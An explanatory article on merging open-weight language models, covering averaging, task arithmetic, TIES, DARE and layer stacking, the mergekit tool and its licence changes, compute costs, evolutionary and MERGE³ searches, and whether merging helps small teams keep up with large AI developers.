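# Open-weight model merging and the resource gap between large AI developers and small teams

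## What is model merging, and why is it said to help small teams?

Model merging combines the weights of two or more existing AI models to make a new one. Weights are the numbers inside a trained model that determine how it responds, and even a small language model has several billion of them. In the simplest form of merging, a program takes two models of identical design and averages their weights at each position. The new model is the same size as either original and may have some of the abilities of both. Merging involves little or no training, so a home computer can be enough for small models.

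Hobbyists made model merging popular, first with image generators. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) reports that enthusiasts' merges of the image model Stable Diffusion were for some time more popular than the original or its retrained versions. Merging caught on with language models after a free toolkit, mergekit, brought the common methods together. Some researchers now see merging as a way for university groups, start-ups and individuals to keep up with companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model.

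### Base models and their derivatives

A developer first pretrains a language model by running an enormous body of text through it and adjusting its weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for a particular task. Fine-tuning trains the base model further on a smaller dataset so that it can, for example, follow instructions or interpret radiological images. Any model made from another is a derivative of it, whether the maker used fine-tuning, merging, compression or an adapter (a small set of extra weights attached to the original).

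An experiment by Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, shows how these pieces work together. It used three models that other developers had derived from Mistral-7B, a base model with seven billion weights that the French company Mistral AI published in September 2023. One was Shisa Gamma, a Japanese model built on a version of Mistral-7B that had gone through a second round of pretraining, on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Japanese text. The other two, WizardMath and Abel, were fine-tuned on mathematics in English.

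Akiba and colleagues wanted a model that could do school mathematics in Japanese. They tested each candidate on 250 word problems and counted an answer as correct only if the final number was right and the written reasoning was in Japanese.

| Model | How its makers produced it | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Pretraining (the shared base) | 2.0% |
| Shisa Gamma 7B | More pretraining on Japanese, then fine-tuning | 9.6% |
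| WizardMath 7B | Fine-tuning on mathematics | 18.4% |
| Abel 7B | Fine-tuning on mathematics | 30.0% |
| Merged model | Merging the three derivatives | 52.0% |

The Japanese model was weak at mathematics and the mathematics models were weak at Japanese, so each failed most of the test. The merged model was the same size as its parents but solved more problems than any of them. Its developers chose the merge settings using evolutionary merging, an automatic search that tries many settings, tests the resulting models and keeps the best.

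The three stages of this family tree differ greatly in cost. The paper doesn't give Mistral AI's costs, but Meta released a comparable family of base models, Llama 2, in the same year. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) count 3.3 million hours of chip time for Llama 2, or about $6 million at the rental prices of February 2024. Akiba and colleagues estimate that the extra Japanese pretraining behind Shisa Gamma took more than 10,000 hours, or more than $18,000 at the same hourly price. Averaging the finished weights costs almost nothing, though searching for good settings can cost much more.

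The merge was possible because the models shared a base. Two networks that start from different random weights can learn the same task but arrange their internal units in different orders. The weight at a given position in one then has no counterpart at that position in the other, and averaging them produces noise. Models derived from the same base mostly keep its arrangement, so ordinary merging works within a family. For example, a derivative of Mistral-7B can be merged with another derivative of Mistral-7B, but not with a derivative of Llama 2.

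### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

Sakana AI could run its experiment because other people had released open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone may download. Many developers don't release their weights. The makers of Claude and GPT, for example, sell access to their leading models through an app or an interface for other programs (an API), and keep the weights on their own machines. People often call open-weight models "open source", as Akiba and colleagues do with the models they merged, but that term has a stricter meaning.

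The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. Anyone must be allowed to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Few well-known models meet this definition. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, those that met it in trials include Pythia and OLMo, both from non-profit laboratories, while those that did not include Llama 2 and Mistral AI's Mixtral. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the training-data information the definition requires. Some models fall in between.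 For example, Nvidia has released much but not all of the training data for its Nemotron models (Lambert, *Open Language Models*, 2026).

Some critics think the definition itself is too lax, because it lets a developer describe data that cannot legally be shared instead of releasing it. Schneier (2024) argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that for a neural network "the training data is the source code", so a definition that lets developers withhold data makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative replies that people who modify trained models do not necessarily go back to the data, and that a stricter rule would shut open-source AI out of fields such as medicine, where privacy law forbids sharing records.

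Akiba and colleagues modified three models without seeing the data behind any of them, which fits the Initiative's account of how people work. They also wanted to compare their merge with the obvious alternative, training one model on all the parents' data together, but they could not because the data for WizardMath, for Abel and for the Japanese base behind Shisa Gamma was unpublished. Developers can merge models using only the weights, but the weights are often not enough to establish what went into a merge or whether another method would have done better.

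### What a downloader can do that a paying user cannot

A paying user of a closed model sends text and receives text. Some companies also sell fine-tuning, but the company chooses the method and keeps the resulting weights. Someone who has downloaded a model can fine-tune it by any method, prune it, merge it with other models, or quantize it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on smaller hardware. Merging requires the weights of every model being combined, so only the company that owns a closed model can merge it.

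Developers can copy some of a closed model's capability by using its answers. In distillation, a developer trains one model on a stronger model's outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who did this with as few as 1,000 examples. However, distillation requires new training and does not give the developer the stronger model's weights.

Running a model locally also keeps data in-house, which matters to a hospital or a bank. A downloaded copy also stays available and unchanged, whereas companies regularly retire hosted models. Kapoor and colleagues point out that this undermines research, since nobody can repeat an experiment on a retired model. Critics of open weights worry about the same permanence, because the publisher cannot recall a dangerous model, see how people use it, or stop them from training its safeguards away.

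A team that can download an open-weight model may still lack the hardware to run it. Mistral-7B takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which a good home computer can handle. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte per weight, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, so nearly everyone who uses a model that size will rent it from a hosting company, much as they would a closed one.

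### The claim

*Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Sapienza University of Rome, makes the case for merging as an equaliser under the heading "A democratic alternative to fine-tuning". In the early years of deep learning, anyone who wanted a model trained it from scratch. Large pretrained models then made fine-tuning the normal route, which was far cheaper and let many more people take part. Crisostomi argues that merging lowers the barrier again because it runs on consumer hardware, sometimes without a graphics processor, and takes less skill. Fine-tuning needs custom code and careful adjustment of training settings, whereas a merge can require only choosing how much of each parent model to mix in. Crisostomi cites the many merges on a public leaderboard as a sign that people have adopted the method, and concludes that, while the resource divide between major labs and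 smaller teams widens, merging offers "a practical path toward reducing this disparity". Later chapters of the thesis add qualifications.

A second argument that merging helps small teams has more to do with learning from users than with cost. Kapoor and colleagues note that the developer of a closed model learns from its users, because every conversation passes through its servers. The developer of an open-weight model generally sees none of this, and the improvements people make to their copies are scattered across thousands of separate derivatives. Merging might gather some of these improvements into one model, roughly as an open-source software project takes in contributions from strangers. Many models are available to merge. Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, now hosts more than three million, by the company's own count as reported on AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* news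 page.

Crisostomi's points about hardware and skill concern how easy merging is. The claim about disparity compares small teams with large developers, and it does not follow from those points. Large developers also merge models. Crisostomi notes that companies often average several fine-tuned versions of one model to get the best performer. Merging narrows the gap only if it helps small teams more than it helps large developers, and whether it does depends partly on which kind of gap is being measured.

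### Access, building and supply

People who say that merging spreads capability may mean that more people can run capable models (access), that more people can make improved models (building), or that more organisations decide which base models exist (supply).

Access is the easiest of these to measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days open-weight models took to match scores that proprietary models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Small teams benefit from a short lag without building anything. So do the East African farmers described by Mozilla, who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal because the model is small enough to run on the phone.

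Sakana AI built its Japanese mathematics model by merging three models, none of which could do the job alone, without asking their makers for data or help. Mozilla gives an example that doesn't involve merging. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them.

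Small teams that merge models still rely on others to supply the base model. Every parent of Sakana AI's Japanese mathematics model descends from Mistral-7B. Sakana AI could choose among the derivatives, but it had no say in how large the base was, what text it was trained on, or whether Mistral AI would ever publish a successor. New suppliers do occasionally appear. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model and released its weights, data and training code, but this required public supercomputers, which merging could not have replaced. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will make the markets for computing and specialised chips, on which all pretraining depends, less concentrated.

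Access, building and supply need not move together. If the best open-weight models keep growing towards the size of Kimi K3, access could widen through cheap hosting while building narrows, because fewer people could afford to alter the weights. Merging could instead spread building to thousands of small teams while narrowing supply to the few developers whose base models they all share. Ordinary merges work only within a family, so a base model with many derivatives offers more possible merge partners than a base with few. This gives people a reason to fine-tune the popular base, and each new derivative makes that base more attractive to the next person. If this is happening, a growing share of published derivatives should trace back to a handful of bases.

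## How does merging work, and what does it cost?

Most merging methods start by averaging the models' weights and then correct for a flaw in the average. In the formulas below, B is the base model's weights, W₁, W₂ and so on are the weights of models fine-tuned from it, and M is the merged model's weights. Most of the formulas apply to one weight position at a time, so merging models with seven billion weights means repeating the same short calculation seven billion times.

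### Averaging

Plain averaging adds up the models' weights at each position and divides by the number of models, n:

M = (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ) / n

A weighted average lets the maker count one model more heavily than another.

Developers usually fine-tune a model many times with different training settings, keep the best version and discard the rest. In *Model soups* (2022), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues averaged the versions instead. They fine-tuned the image model CLIP 72 times and tested the results on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The best single version classified 80.38% of the photographs correctly, and the average of all 72 classified 79.97% correctly. They then added versions to the average one at a time, starting with the best, and kept each only if accuracy on a separate set of photographs did not fall. This selective average reached 81.03%. Running all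 72 models and combining their answers reached 81.19%, but takes 72 times as much computation for every photograph.

Spherical interpolation, or SLERP, averages two models along a curve. It treats each model's weights as an arrow in a space with one dimension per weight. If two arrows of equal length point in different directions, the midpoint of the straight line between their tips lies closer to the origin than either tip, so a plain average shrinks the weights. SLERP follows the arc between the tips and keeps the length. With Ω as the angle between the arrows and t as a setting that runs from 0 (only the first model) to 1 (only the second), the formula is:

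M = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] × W₁ + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] × W₂

For arrows at right angles, a plain average has only 71% of the original length, while SLERP preserves all of it. But two fine-tunes of the same base model point in almost the same direction, and as the angle Ω between them approaches zero, SLERP becomes an ordinary weighted average. This is probably why the two methods gave almost the same results when Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues merged Meditron-7B, a medical model, with the chat version of Llama 2 7B (*Arcee's MergeKit*, 2024). On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the SLERP merge scored 39.2% and the plain average 39.1%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they scored 48.0% and 48.4%.

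### Adding task vectors

A task vector is the difference that fine-tuning made: T₁ = W₁ − B. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, add up the task vectors of several models, multiply the total by a scale λ, and add the result to the base:

M = B + λ × (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ)

If λ is 1/n, this gives the plain average. The advantage of task arithmetic is that the maker can choose another value. Ilharco and colleagues chose theirs by testing several on held-out data. They merged fine-tunes of CLIP from a set of eight, each specialised in one kind of image, such as traffic signs or satellite pictures. Merging two preserved 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and merging all eight preserved 91.2%.

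Task vectors can also be subtracted. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on toxic internet comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of the model's outputs that a classifier rated toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and its ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed.

Crisostomi uses a simplified case to explain why adding the changes from separate training runs can produce something useful. Training works by gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step, adjusting the weights in the direction that most reduces the error. If each fine-tuning run took only one step, calculated from its whole dataset, adding the task vectors would give the same result as one step calculated from all the datasets together, with λ setting its size. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, and each depends on where the last one ended, so the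 match is only approximate.

### Interference

Suppose fine-tuning on mathematics raised one weight by 0.4, and fine-tuning on Japanese lowered the same weight by 0.1. The average change is +0.15. If the mathematics skill depended on the full +0.4, averaging has removed more than half of that change. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) calls this interference and traces it to two causes: changes in opposite directions, as in this example, and changes that don't matter diluting those that do. If the Japanese model had left the weight alone, the average would still fall to +0.2, and with eight more such models it would fall to +0.04.

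Their method, TIES, has three steps:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping only its largest changes (20% of them, by default) and setting the rest to zero.
2. At each position, add up the remaining changes and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the non-zero changes that have the same sign as the total.

The program then multiplies the result by λ and adds it to the base, as in task arithmetic. In symbols, if S is the set of models whose trimmed change at a position has the winning sign, and |S| is the number of models in it:

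M = B + λ × (sum of the trimmed changes in S) / |S|

In the example, the sum of +0.4 and −0.1 is positive, so TIES ignores the −0.1 and keeps +0.4. The merged weight now matches the mathematics model's exactly, but it is 0.5 away from the Japanese model's, compared with 0.25 under plain averaging. TIES therefore works only if small changes are mostly dispensable. Yadav and colleagues tested this on eleven fine-tuned models and found that each performed about as well with only the largest 20% of its changes.

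TIES did not always score highest. With default settings on one small image model, it averaged 72.4% across the tasks, compared with 65.8% for plain averaging and 60.4% for task arithmetic. But on the language model T5-base, task arithmetic scored 73.2% and TIES scored 69.7%. Separately fine-tuned models did much better than any of the merges, averaging 90.5% on the image tasks and 82.8% on the language tasks.

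Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, remove changes at random. Their method, DARE, sets each change to zero with probability p and enlarges the survivors to compensate:

new T = 0 with probability p, or T / (1 − p) otherwise

On average the change is the same as before, since (1 − p) × T / (1 − p) = T. Each unit in a network adds up thousands of weighted inputs, so most of the random errors cancel out. Yu and colleagues could delete 90% of the changes in many fine-tuned models with little effect, and 99% in a model with 70 billion weights. Without the enlargement, deleting 30% or 40% of the changes made the models noticeably worse.

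DARE only prepares the task vectors, and the maker still needs task arithmetic or TIES to combine them. If p is 0.9, the changes from two models both survive at only 1% of positions, so they rarely collide. Applied to the example weight, the methods give these results:

| Method | Change to the weight |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | +0.15 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | +0.3 |
| TIES, λ = 1 | +0.4 |
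| DARE with p = 0.5, then task arithmetic with λ = 1 | 0, −0.2, +0.6 or +0.8, with equal probability |

The numbers in the example are much larger than real ones. Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually changes a weight by less than 0.002. When a model had gone through further pretraining, the changes reached about 0.03 and DARE stopped working. Meditron is such a model, made by continuing Llama 2's pretraining on a large body of medical text. When Goddard and colleagues merged it using DARE and TIES together, the result scored 41.2% on MMLU, seven points below the plain average and five below the Llama 2 chat model. TIES alone scored 45.0%. Crisostomi thinks that task arithmetic already works quite well for language models and that more elaborate methods don't usually bring double-digit improvements.

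Yu and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning mainly unlocks abilities the base model already had, because it changes the weights so little and most of the changes are easy to remove. If they are right, much of what a merge combines was already in the shared base, and whoever pretrained that base paid for it.

### Stacking layers

A language model passes text through a series of layers. Each layer reads a running total, does a calculation and adds its result to the total for the next layer to read. Layer stacking copies whole layers from two or more models and places them one after another, without averaging anything. A recipe published by the company Deci takes the first 24 layers of one 13-billion-weight model and the last 20 of another. If A₁ to A₄₀ are the layers of the first model and C₁ to C₄₀ those of the second, the new model is:

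A₁ → A₂ → … → A₂₄ → C₂₁ → C₂₂ → … → C₄₀

The merged model has 44 layers instead of 40, and text passes through layers 21 to 24 twice, once in each parent's version. Stacks like this can work without further training, probably because layers from related models read and write the running total passed between layers in nearly the same format, and because each layer adds only a modest amount to it.

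Hobbyists call models made by stacking layers "frankenmerges". Goddard and colleagues give the example of Goliath-120b, a popular model with about 120 billion weights. Another model with duplicated layers later led a public leaderboard. Companies also used stacking to make SOLAR-10.7B and Yi-9B, but they then trained the enlarged models further.

### Why the models need a common base

All the methods except stacking combine the weights at matching positions, so the models must have the same architecture, meaning the same number of layers with the same dimensions. Their vocabularies can differ slightly. If one model lacks a token that another has, merging software can use the base model's weights for that token.

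Models that share an architecture can still merge badly. For example, a tiny network can calculate x − y using two internal units. In one version, unit 1 holds x, unit 2 holds y, and the output is unit 1 minus unit 2. Another version swaps the units, so unit 1 holds y, unit 2 holds x, and the output is unit 2 minus unit 1. Both versions are correct, but averaging their weights produces a network that always outputs zero. Each of its units holds half of x plus half of y, and the output multiplies each unit by zero because +1 and −1 cancel.

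Larger networks have far more equivalent orderings of their units. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) calculate that a simple network with three layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸, compared with around 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe. Two networks trained separately will almost never share the same ordering, but fine-tuned models normally keep the ordering of their base model.

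Fine-tuning also keeps models close together. In *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) give a standard bound on how much averaging two fully trained models can hurt:

error of the average − average error of the parents ≤ (L / 8) × d²

Here d is the distance between the two sets of weights, and L measures how sharply the error can curve as the weights change. If two models are fifteen times as far apart, roughly the ratio between changes of 0.03 and 0.002, the limit is 225 times higher. This is only the worst case, and plain averaging still worked well on Meditron, which had moved a long way from Llama 2.

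Researchers have looked for ways to merge models that do not share a base. They measure success by the loss barrier, which is how much the error rises along the straight line between the two models' weights, compared with the average error at the two ends. Ainsworth and colleagues reordered the units of one network to match another's before averaging their weights. This removed the barrier between two separately trained networks that classify small photographs.

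Aligning transformers, the design behind modern language models, takes more than reordering, because their internal signals can also be rotated without affecting the output. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, corrected for rotations too and found the first low-barrier paths between separately trained GPT-2 models. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, adjusted both models towards each other instead of fitting one to the other. They almost eliminated the barrier for language models with 160 million weights and left only a small one for models with billions.

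These results may eventually loosen the shared-base rule, which would weaken the incentive to build on whichever base is already popular. For now, the method is much more demanding than ordinary merging. Li and Shen use gradient descent to find the alignment, repeatedly testing blends of the two models on data and adjusting it, so the maker needs data and training hardware. A low barrier shows that the blend predicts text about as well as its parents do, but not that a blend of a mathematics model and a Japanese model can do mathematics in Japanese.

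### The mergekit software

Most people who merge language models don't program the formulas themselves. They use mergekit, which Charles Goddard, a former NASA and Apple engineer, started in August 2023. According to MacCarthy (2024), in *Arcee AI + mergekit*, Goddard had read the research on merging and found that the code was hard to get. The user writes a short text file that names the models, the method and its settings. A TIES merge of two models might look like this, where "density" is the share of changes to keep:

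```
merge_method: ties
base_model: mistral-7b
models:
  - model: japanese-model
    parameters: {weight: 0.5, density: 0.2}
  - model: mathematics-model
    parameters: {weight: 0.5, density: 0.2}
dtype: bfloat16
```

One command then runs the merge, and the user can upload the result to Hugging Face. Because the configuration file contains the full recipe, other people can repeat or alter the merge. The documentation for Arcee AI's *mergekit* lists fifteen groups of methods, including all those described above.

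Arcee AI, an American company that builds and sells language models, took over mergekit in early 2024 and hired Goddard. Writing for the company that March, MacCarthy reported its promise to keep the software open source. In February 2025 Arcee AI moved new versions from the LGPL, an open-source licence, to the Business Source License, which restricts some commercial use. In *Meet MergeKit v0.1*, Goddard and Atkins (2025) explained that unrestricted use by large companies could threaten the project's funding. Large corporations and "highly successful startups" that used mergekit in production would have to negotiate a paid licence, while personal, research and non-commercial users would notice no difference.

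Arcee AI reversed the decision on 31 October 2025. Atkins (2025) says in *Mergekit Returns To Its Roots* that engineers had to consult lawyers and start-ups hesitated, even when the custom terms allowed them to use the software. The LGPL lets anyone use mergekit in a commercial product, but anyone who distributes a modified version of the library must publish their changes. The licence was still in force in late October 2026, when Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* index listed Arcee AI as the owner and showed a code update from the previous week.

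Arcee AI could change the licence again for future versions of mergekit, but it could not withdraw the versions it has already published under the LGPL, and other developers could build on those. They could also write a replacement, since the methods are public and plain averaging takes only a few lines of code. A small team that depends on mergekit is therefore in a much safer position than one that depends on a particular company to keep publishing base models.

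### The cost of a merge

Merging three fine-tunes of a seven-billion-weight model by task arithmetic, with a separate scale for each, takes nine operations per weight: three subtractions to find the task vectors, three multiplications to scale them and three additions to combine them with the base. The total is about 6 × 10¹⁰ operations.

Training takes far more computation than merging because the computer must use every weight for every token of text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. Pretraining the same 7-billion-weight model on two trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 2, therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²), or 8.4 × 10²² operations. Testing a finished model takes only two operations per weight per token because it only makes predictions.

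| Step, for a model with 7 billion weights | Operations | Compared with the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Merging three fine-tunes | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 1 |
| Testing once on 250 problems of 400 tokens each | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 23,000 times |
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 70 million times |
| Further pretraining on 100 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 70 billion times |
| Pretraining on 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²² | 1.4 trillion times |

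Storage is a bigger constraint than arithmetic. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the three fine-tunes, their base and the merged result take up 70 gigabytes of disk space. Downloading the three fine-tunes and the base takes more than an hour over a home connection of 100 megabits per second. Holding all five models in memory at once would also require 70 gigabytes, more than most home computers have. The mergekit software avoids this by loading one block of weights at a time. The largest block in Llama 2 7B is about 260 megabytes, so five copies fit in less than 1.5 gigabytes. Goddard and colleagues say the software can run on a laptop with no graphics processor.

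Storage needs grow in proportion to model size. The same merge takes 700 gigabytes of disk space for models with 70 billion weights. For models as large as Kimi K3, it would take 28 terabytes.

### What the low price leaves out

The merge in the table takes little compute because other people have already trained the base model and the fine-tunes. But a team that fine-tunes a downloaded model doesn't do any pretraining either, so the trillionfold difference is a poor measure of what merging saves such a team, and fine-tuning is a fairer comparison. At a realistic 10¹⁴ operations per second, fine-tuning on 100 million tokens would take one data-centre chip about twelve hours and cost a little over $20 at the rental price Kapoor and colleagues used in their estimate for Llama 2.

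Merging therefore saves little computing time for a model of this size. It helps a team more by sparing it the work of collecting training data, in addition to the savings in skill and hardware that Crisostomi describes. Fine-tuning every weight by the usual method takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 112 gigabytes for this model, more than any ordinary home graphics card has. Training an adapter takes much less memory.

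Testing takes more compute than merging, and developers usually test more than once. Each new value of λ produces a different model, and nobody can tell from the weights alone which one is best. Ilharco and colleagues found 427 compatible models on Hugging Face and tried adding each one's task vector to their own fine-tunes for four language tasks. The best additions raised the average score from 78.1 to 78.6. TIES has default settings for people without test data, but they still can't know whether the merge worked until they test it. Evolutionary merging can require thousands of tests.

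Running a merged model the same size as its parents takes as much computation as running any one of them, and it saves memory for someone who would otherwise keep three specialists loaded. A stacked model is larger and needs more computation for every token it produces. Even the seven-billion-weight merged model needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, so generating five tokens takes more computation than the merge did. A team that serves a thousand answers a day, each 500 tokens long, uses over 100,000 times as much computation every day as it used for merging.

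## How much capability does merging add?

Sakana AI's merged model solved 52% of its Japanese mathematics problems, 22 percentage points more than its best parent. Gains in other experiments have ranged from less than one point to about that size. The large gains come from tasks that need two skills when no single parent has both, and finding these gains usually takes a lot of testing.

### Evolutionary merging

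A TIES merge of three models has a weight and a density for each parent. Hobbyists mostly choose these settings by trial and error, which evolutionary merging automates:

1. The program picks a batch of settings at random, builds a merged model from each, and scores every model on a set of practice questions.
2. It keeps the settings that scored best and makes new ones by blending pairs of them and changing the results slightly.
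3. It builds and scores the new models, then goes back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The search involves no training, but it needs practice questions that a computer can mark. Akiba and colleagues built about 1,000 merges for their Japanese mathematics model and tested each one on about 1,000 problems, which meant generating about a million answers.

In *MERGE³*, Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025) estimate that this testing takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly as many as fine-tuning a seven-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens, and that the search would last 62 days on one Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end home graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Fine-tuning uses a chip far more efficiently than testing does, because it processes a whole text at once, while a model being tested writes its answers one token at a time. Mencattini and colleagues say that public repositories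 contain almost no evolutionary merges because the search takes so much computation.

### MERGE³

The MERGE³ method builds fewer merges and tests each one on far fewer questions. One of its developers is Crisostomi, who argues that merging is an equaliser.

The difficulty with a short test is luck. A model that can solve 40% of all problems will often solve 30% or 50% of a random twenty. MERGE³ corrects for this with item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different questions. The theory gives each model a list of abilities, g (fifteen numbers in MERGE³), and gives each question a difficulty, d, and a list, a, of how much it draws on each ability:

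probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a·g))

Here a·g means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. Mencattini and colleagues worked out a and d from many models' published results on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They then had each parent model answer the full set of questions once, which gave them the parents' abilities, g₁ and g₂. For a merged model, they assumed that the abilities are a blend of its parents':

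g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂

A merged model answers between 20 and 100 questions, chosen at random. The program finds the values of s₁ and s₂ that best fit those answers, then uses the formula to predict how the model would do on the rest:

estimated score = (correct answers given + correct answers predicted) / all questions

Suppose a candidate answers 12 of 20 questions correctly, and the formula predicts 392 correct answers on the other 980. The score on the short test alone would be 60%, but the estimate for the full test is (12 + 392) / 1,000, or 40.4%. Because of interference, abilities don't combine this neatly. Crisostomi reports that in tests on school mathematics, a refined version of the estimate was still wrong by 5.7 points on average.

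The table compares the resulting Japanese mathematics models with Sakana AI's. Mencattini and colleagues tested all of them under the same conditions, so Sakana AI's model has a slightly different score here.

| Search | Merges built | Questions per merge | Estimated time on one RTX 4090 | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI | 1,000 | 1,000 | 62 days | 49% |
| MERGE³ | 175 | 100 | 21 hours | 42% |
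| MERGE³ | 175 | 50 | 12 hours 20 minutes | 38% |
| MERGE³ | 175 | 30 | 10 hours 30 minutes | 38% |
| MERGE³ | 175 | 20 | 10 hours 15 minutes | 34% |

The paper reports a fiftyfold reduction in operations, to 7.7 × 10¹⁶. Part of that reduction comes from building 175 merges instead of 1,000, which cuts the work almost sixfold without any statistics. An early version of the paper said that MERGE³ preserved performance, but the abstract published by the conference says it retains "a large fraction" of it, which fits the table better. Going from 100 questions to 20 halves the time but lowers the score by eight points. Below about 50 questions, most of the time is probably spent building and loading the merged models.

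MERGE³ also needs difficulty data for each question, which it gets from a public leaderboard. A team with a new test in a language that no leaderboard covers would not have this data. The team could still search using 100 random questions and accept a typical error of about five points per candidate.

### Percentages and baselines

Mencattini and colleagues report gains of 10–20% on translated mathematics problems and up to 19% on ARC, a multiple-choice test of school science. The ARC results show that these are percentage points:

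| Language | Single-language model | Merged model | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 61% | 69% | 8 | 13% |
| English | 75% | 79% | 4 | 5% |
| German | 61% | 72% | 11 | 18% |
| Dutch | 50% | 69% | 19 | 38% |

One merged model produced all four scores in the third column. Each is compared with the score of that language's own parent model, which for English was Mistral-7B, the shared base. The 19-point gain is over a Dutch model that answered only half the questions correctly, so part of it may reflect a weak starting point.

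The paper describes the baseline for the mathematics problems in two ways. Its introduction compares MERGE³ with standard merging methods, while its results section says that the merged models beat both of their parents by 10–20%. The second comparison matters more to a team that already has the parents. Standard merges were easier to beat because they often did worse than the parents. In a related test, Crisostomi merged the four ARC models with TIES and DARE but without a search, and put 20 worked examples in the prompt. The merged model scored about 23% in every language, slightly below chance. MERGE³ also used TIES and DARE, so most of the difference came from the search for settings.

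A search can also pick merges that score well on its test questions without being more capable. If 175 equally good merges each answer 20 questions, some will do well by chance, and the program will keep those. Mencattini and colleagues guarded against this by reporting scores on questions not used in the search. But both sets of questions came from the same collection, so the scores are weak evidence of ability in other kinds of mathematics.

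The researchers also ran the search on an Italian model merged with itself. The score fell, and they concluded that the gains elsewhere came from transfer between models rather than from fitting the format of the questions. This check is weaker than it sounds, because averaging a model with itself gives back the same model at any setting, so the search had little room to fit anything.

### More specialists or a larger base

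A team can try to improve a merge by adding more specialist models or starting from a larger base model. In *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of each. They used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 family in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion weights. For each size, they trained nine specialists covering five branches of mathematics, three sciences and programming. They then merged different combinations of these specialists using four methods, producing 10,866 merged models.

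They scored the models by loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to each token that actually comes next in a text. This formula fitted the average results closely:

loss = L₀ + B / N^β + A / (N^γ × (k + b))

N is the size of the base model, k is the number of specialist models, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The first two terms are a floor that depends only on the size of the base model. The last term shrinks as the team adds specialist models.

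Wang and colleagues explain the shape of the last term by treating each task vector as a random draw. Each specialist's changes include a part shared by all the specialists and a part of its own. Averaging k task vectors keeps the shared part, while the individual parts partly cancel, leaving a variance proportional to 1/k. This variance raises the loss by a roughly proportional amount. As more specialists are merged, the loss therefore approaches that of a model that contains only their average change and lacks the full skill of every specialist.

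With nine specialists, the loss fell from 0.739 for the base with 0.5 billion weights to 0.430 for the base with 32 billion. The geometric mean of the probability given to the correct next token therefore rose from 48% to 65%.

Adding specialists helped much less after the first few. Merging five gave about 85% of the improvement from merging nine, and merging six gave about 90%. Setting b to 0.5 roughly reproduces these figures. With that value, the second specialist accounts for 48% of the total improvement, the third for 20% and the ninth for 2%. Any number of further specialists would add less than a fifth of the improvement from the first nine.

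A team limited to a very small base therefore can't make up for the base's size by merging more models. But merging doesn't restrict a team to small bases. At four bits per weight, a 32-billion-weight model takes 16 gigabytes and fits on an RTX 4090, and mergekit can build the merge from disk. A MERGE³ search with 100 questions per merge would take about four days instead of one, if speed falls in proportion to size. Finding good published specialists of that size is harder, and Wang and colleagues trained their own.

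The choice of merging method also matters less for larger models. With 32 billion weights and eight specialists, the losses from the four methods were within about 2% of each other. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), a study of medical language models, likewise summarizes earlier research as showing that larger models usually merge better and that the methods perform comparably at scale. A small team working with large models can therefore use plain averaging without losing much.

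However, loss isn't the same as ability. When Wang and colleagues tested merged Llama models on ordinary benchmarks, scores improved little after about three specialists and varied more from one merge to another. They say readers should not expect benchmark scores to follow their formula.

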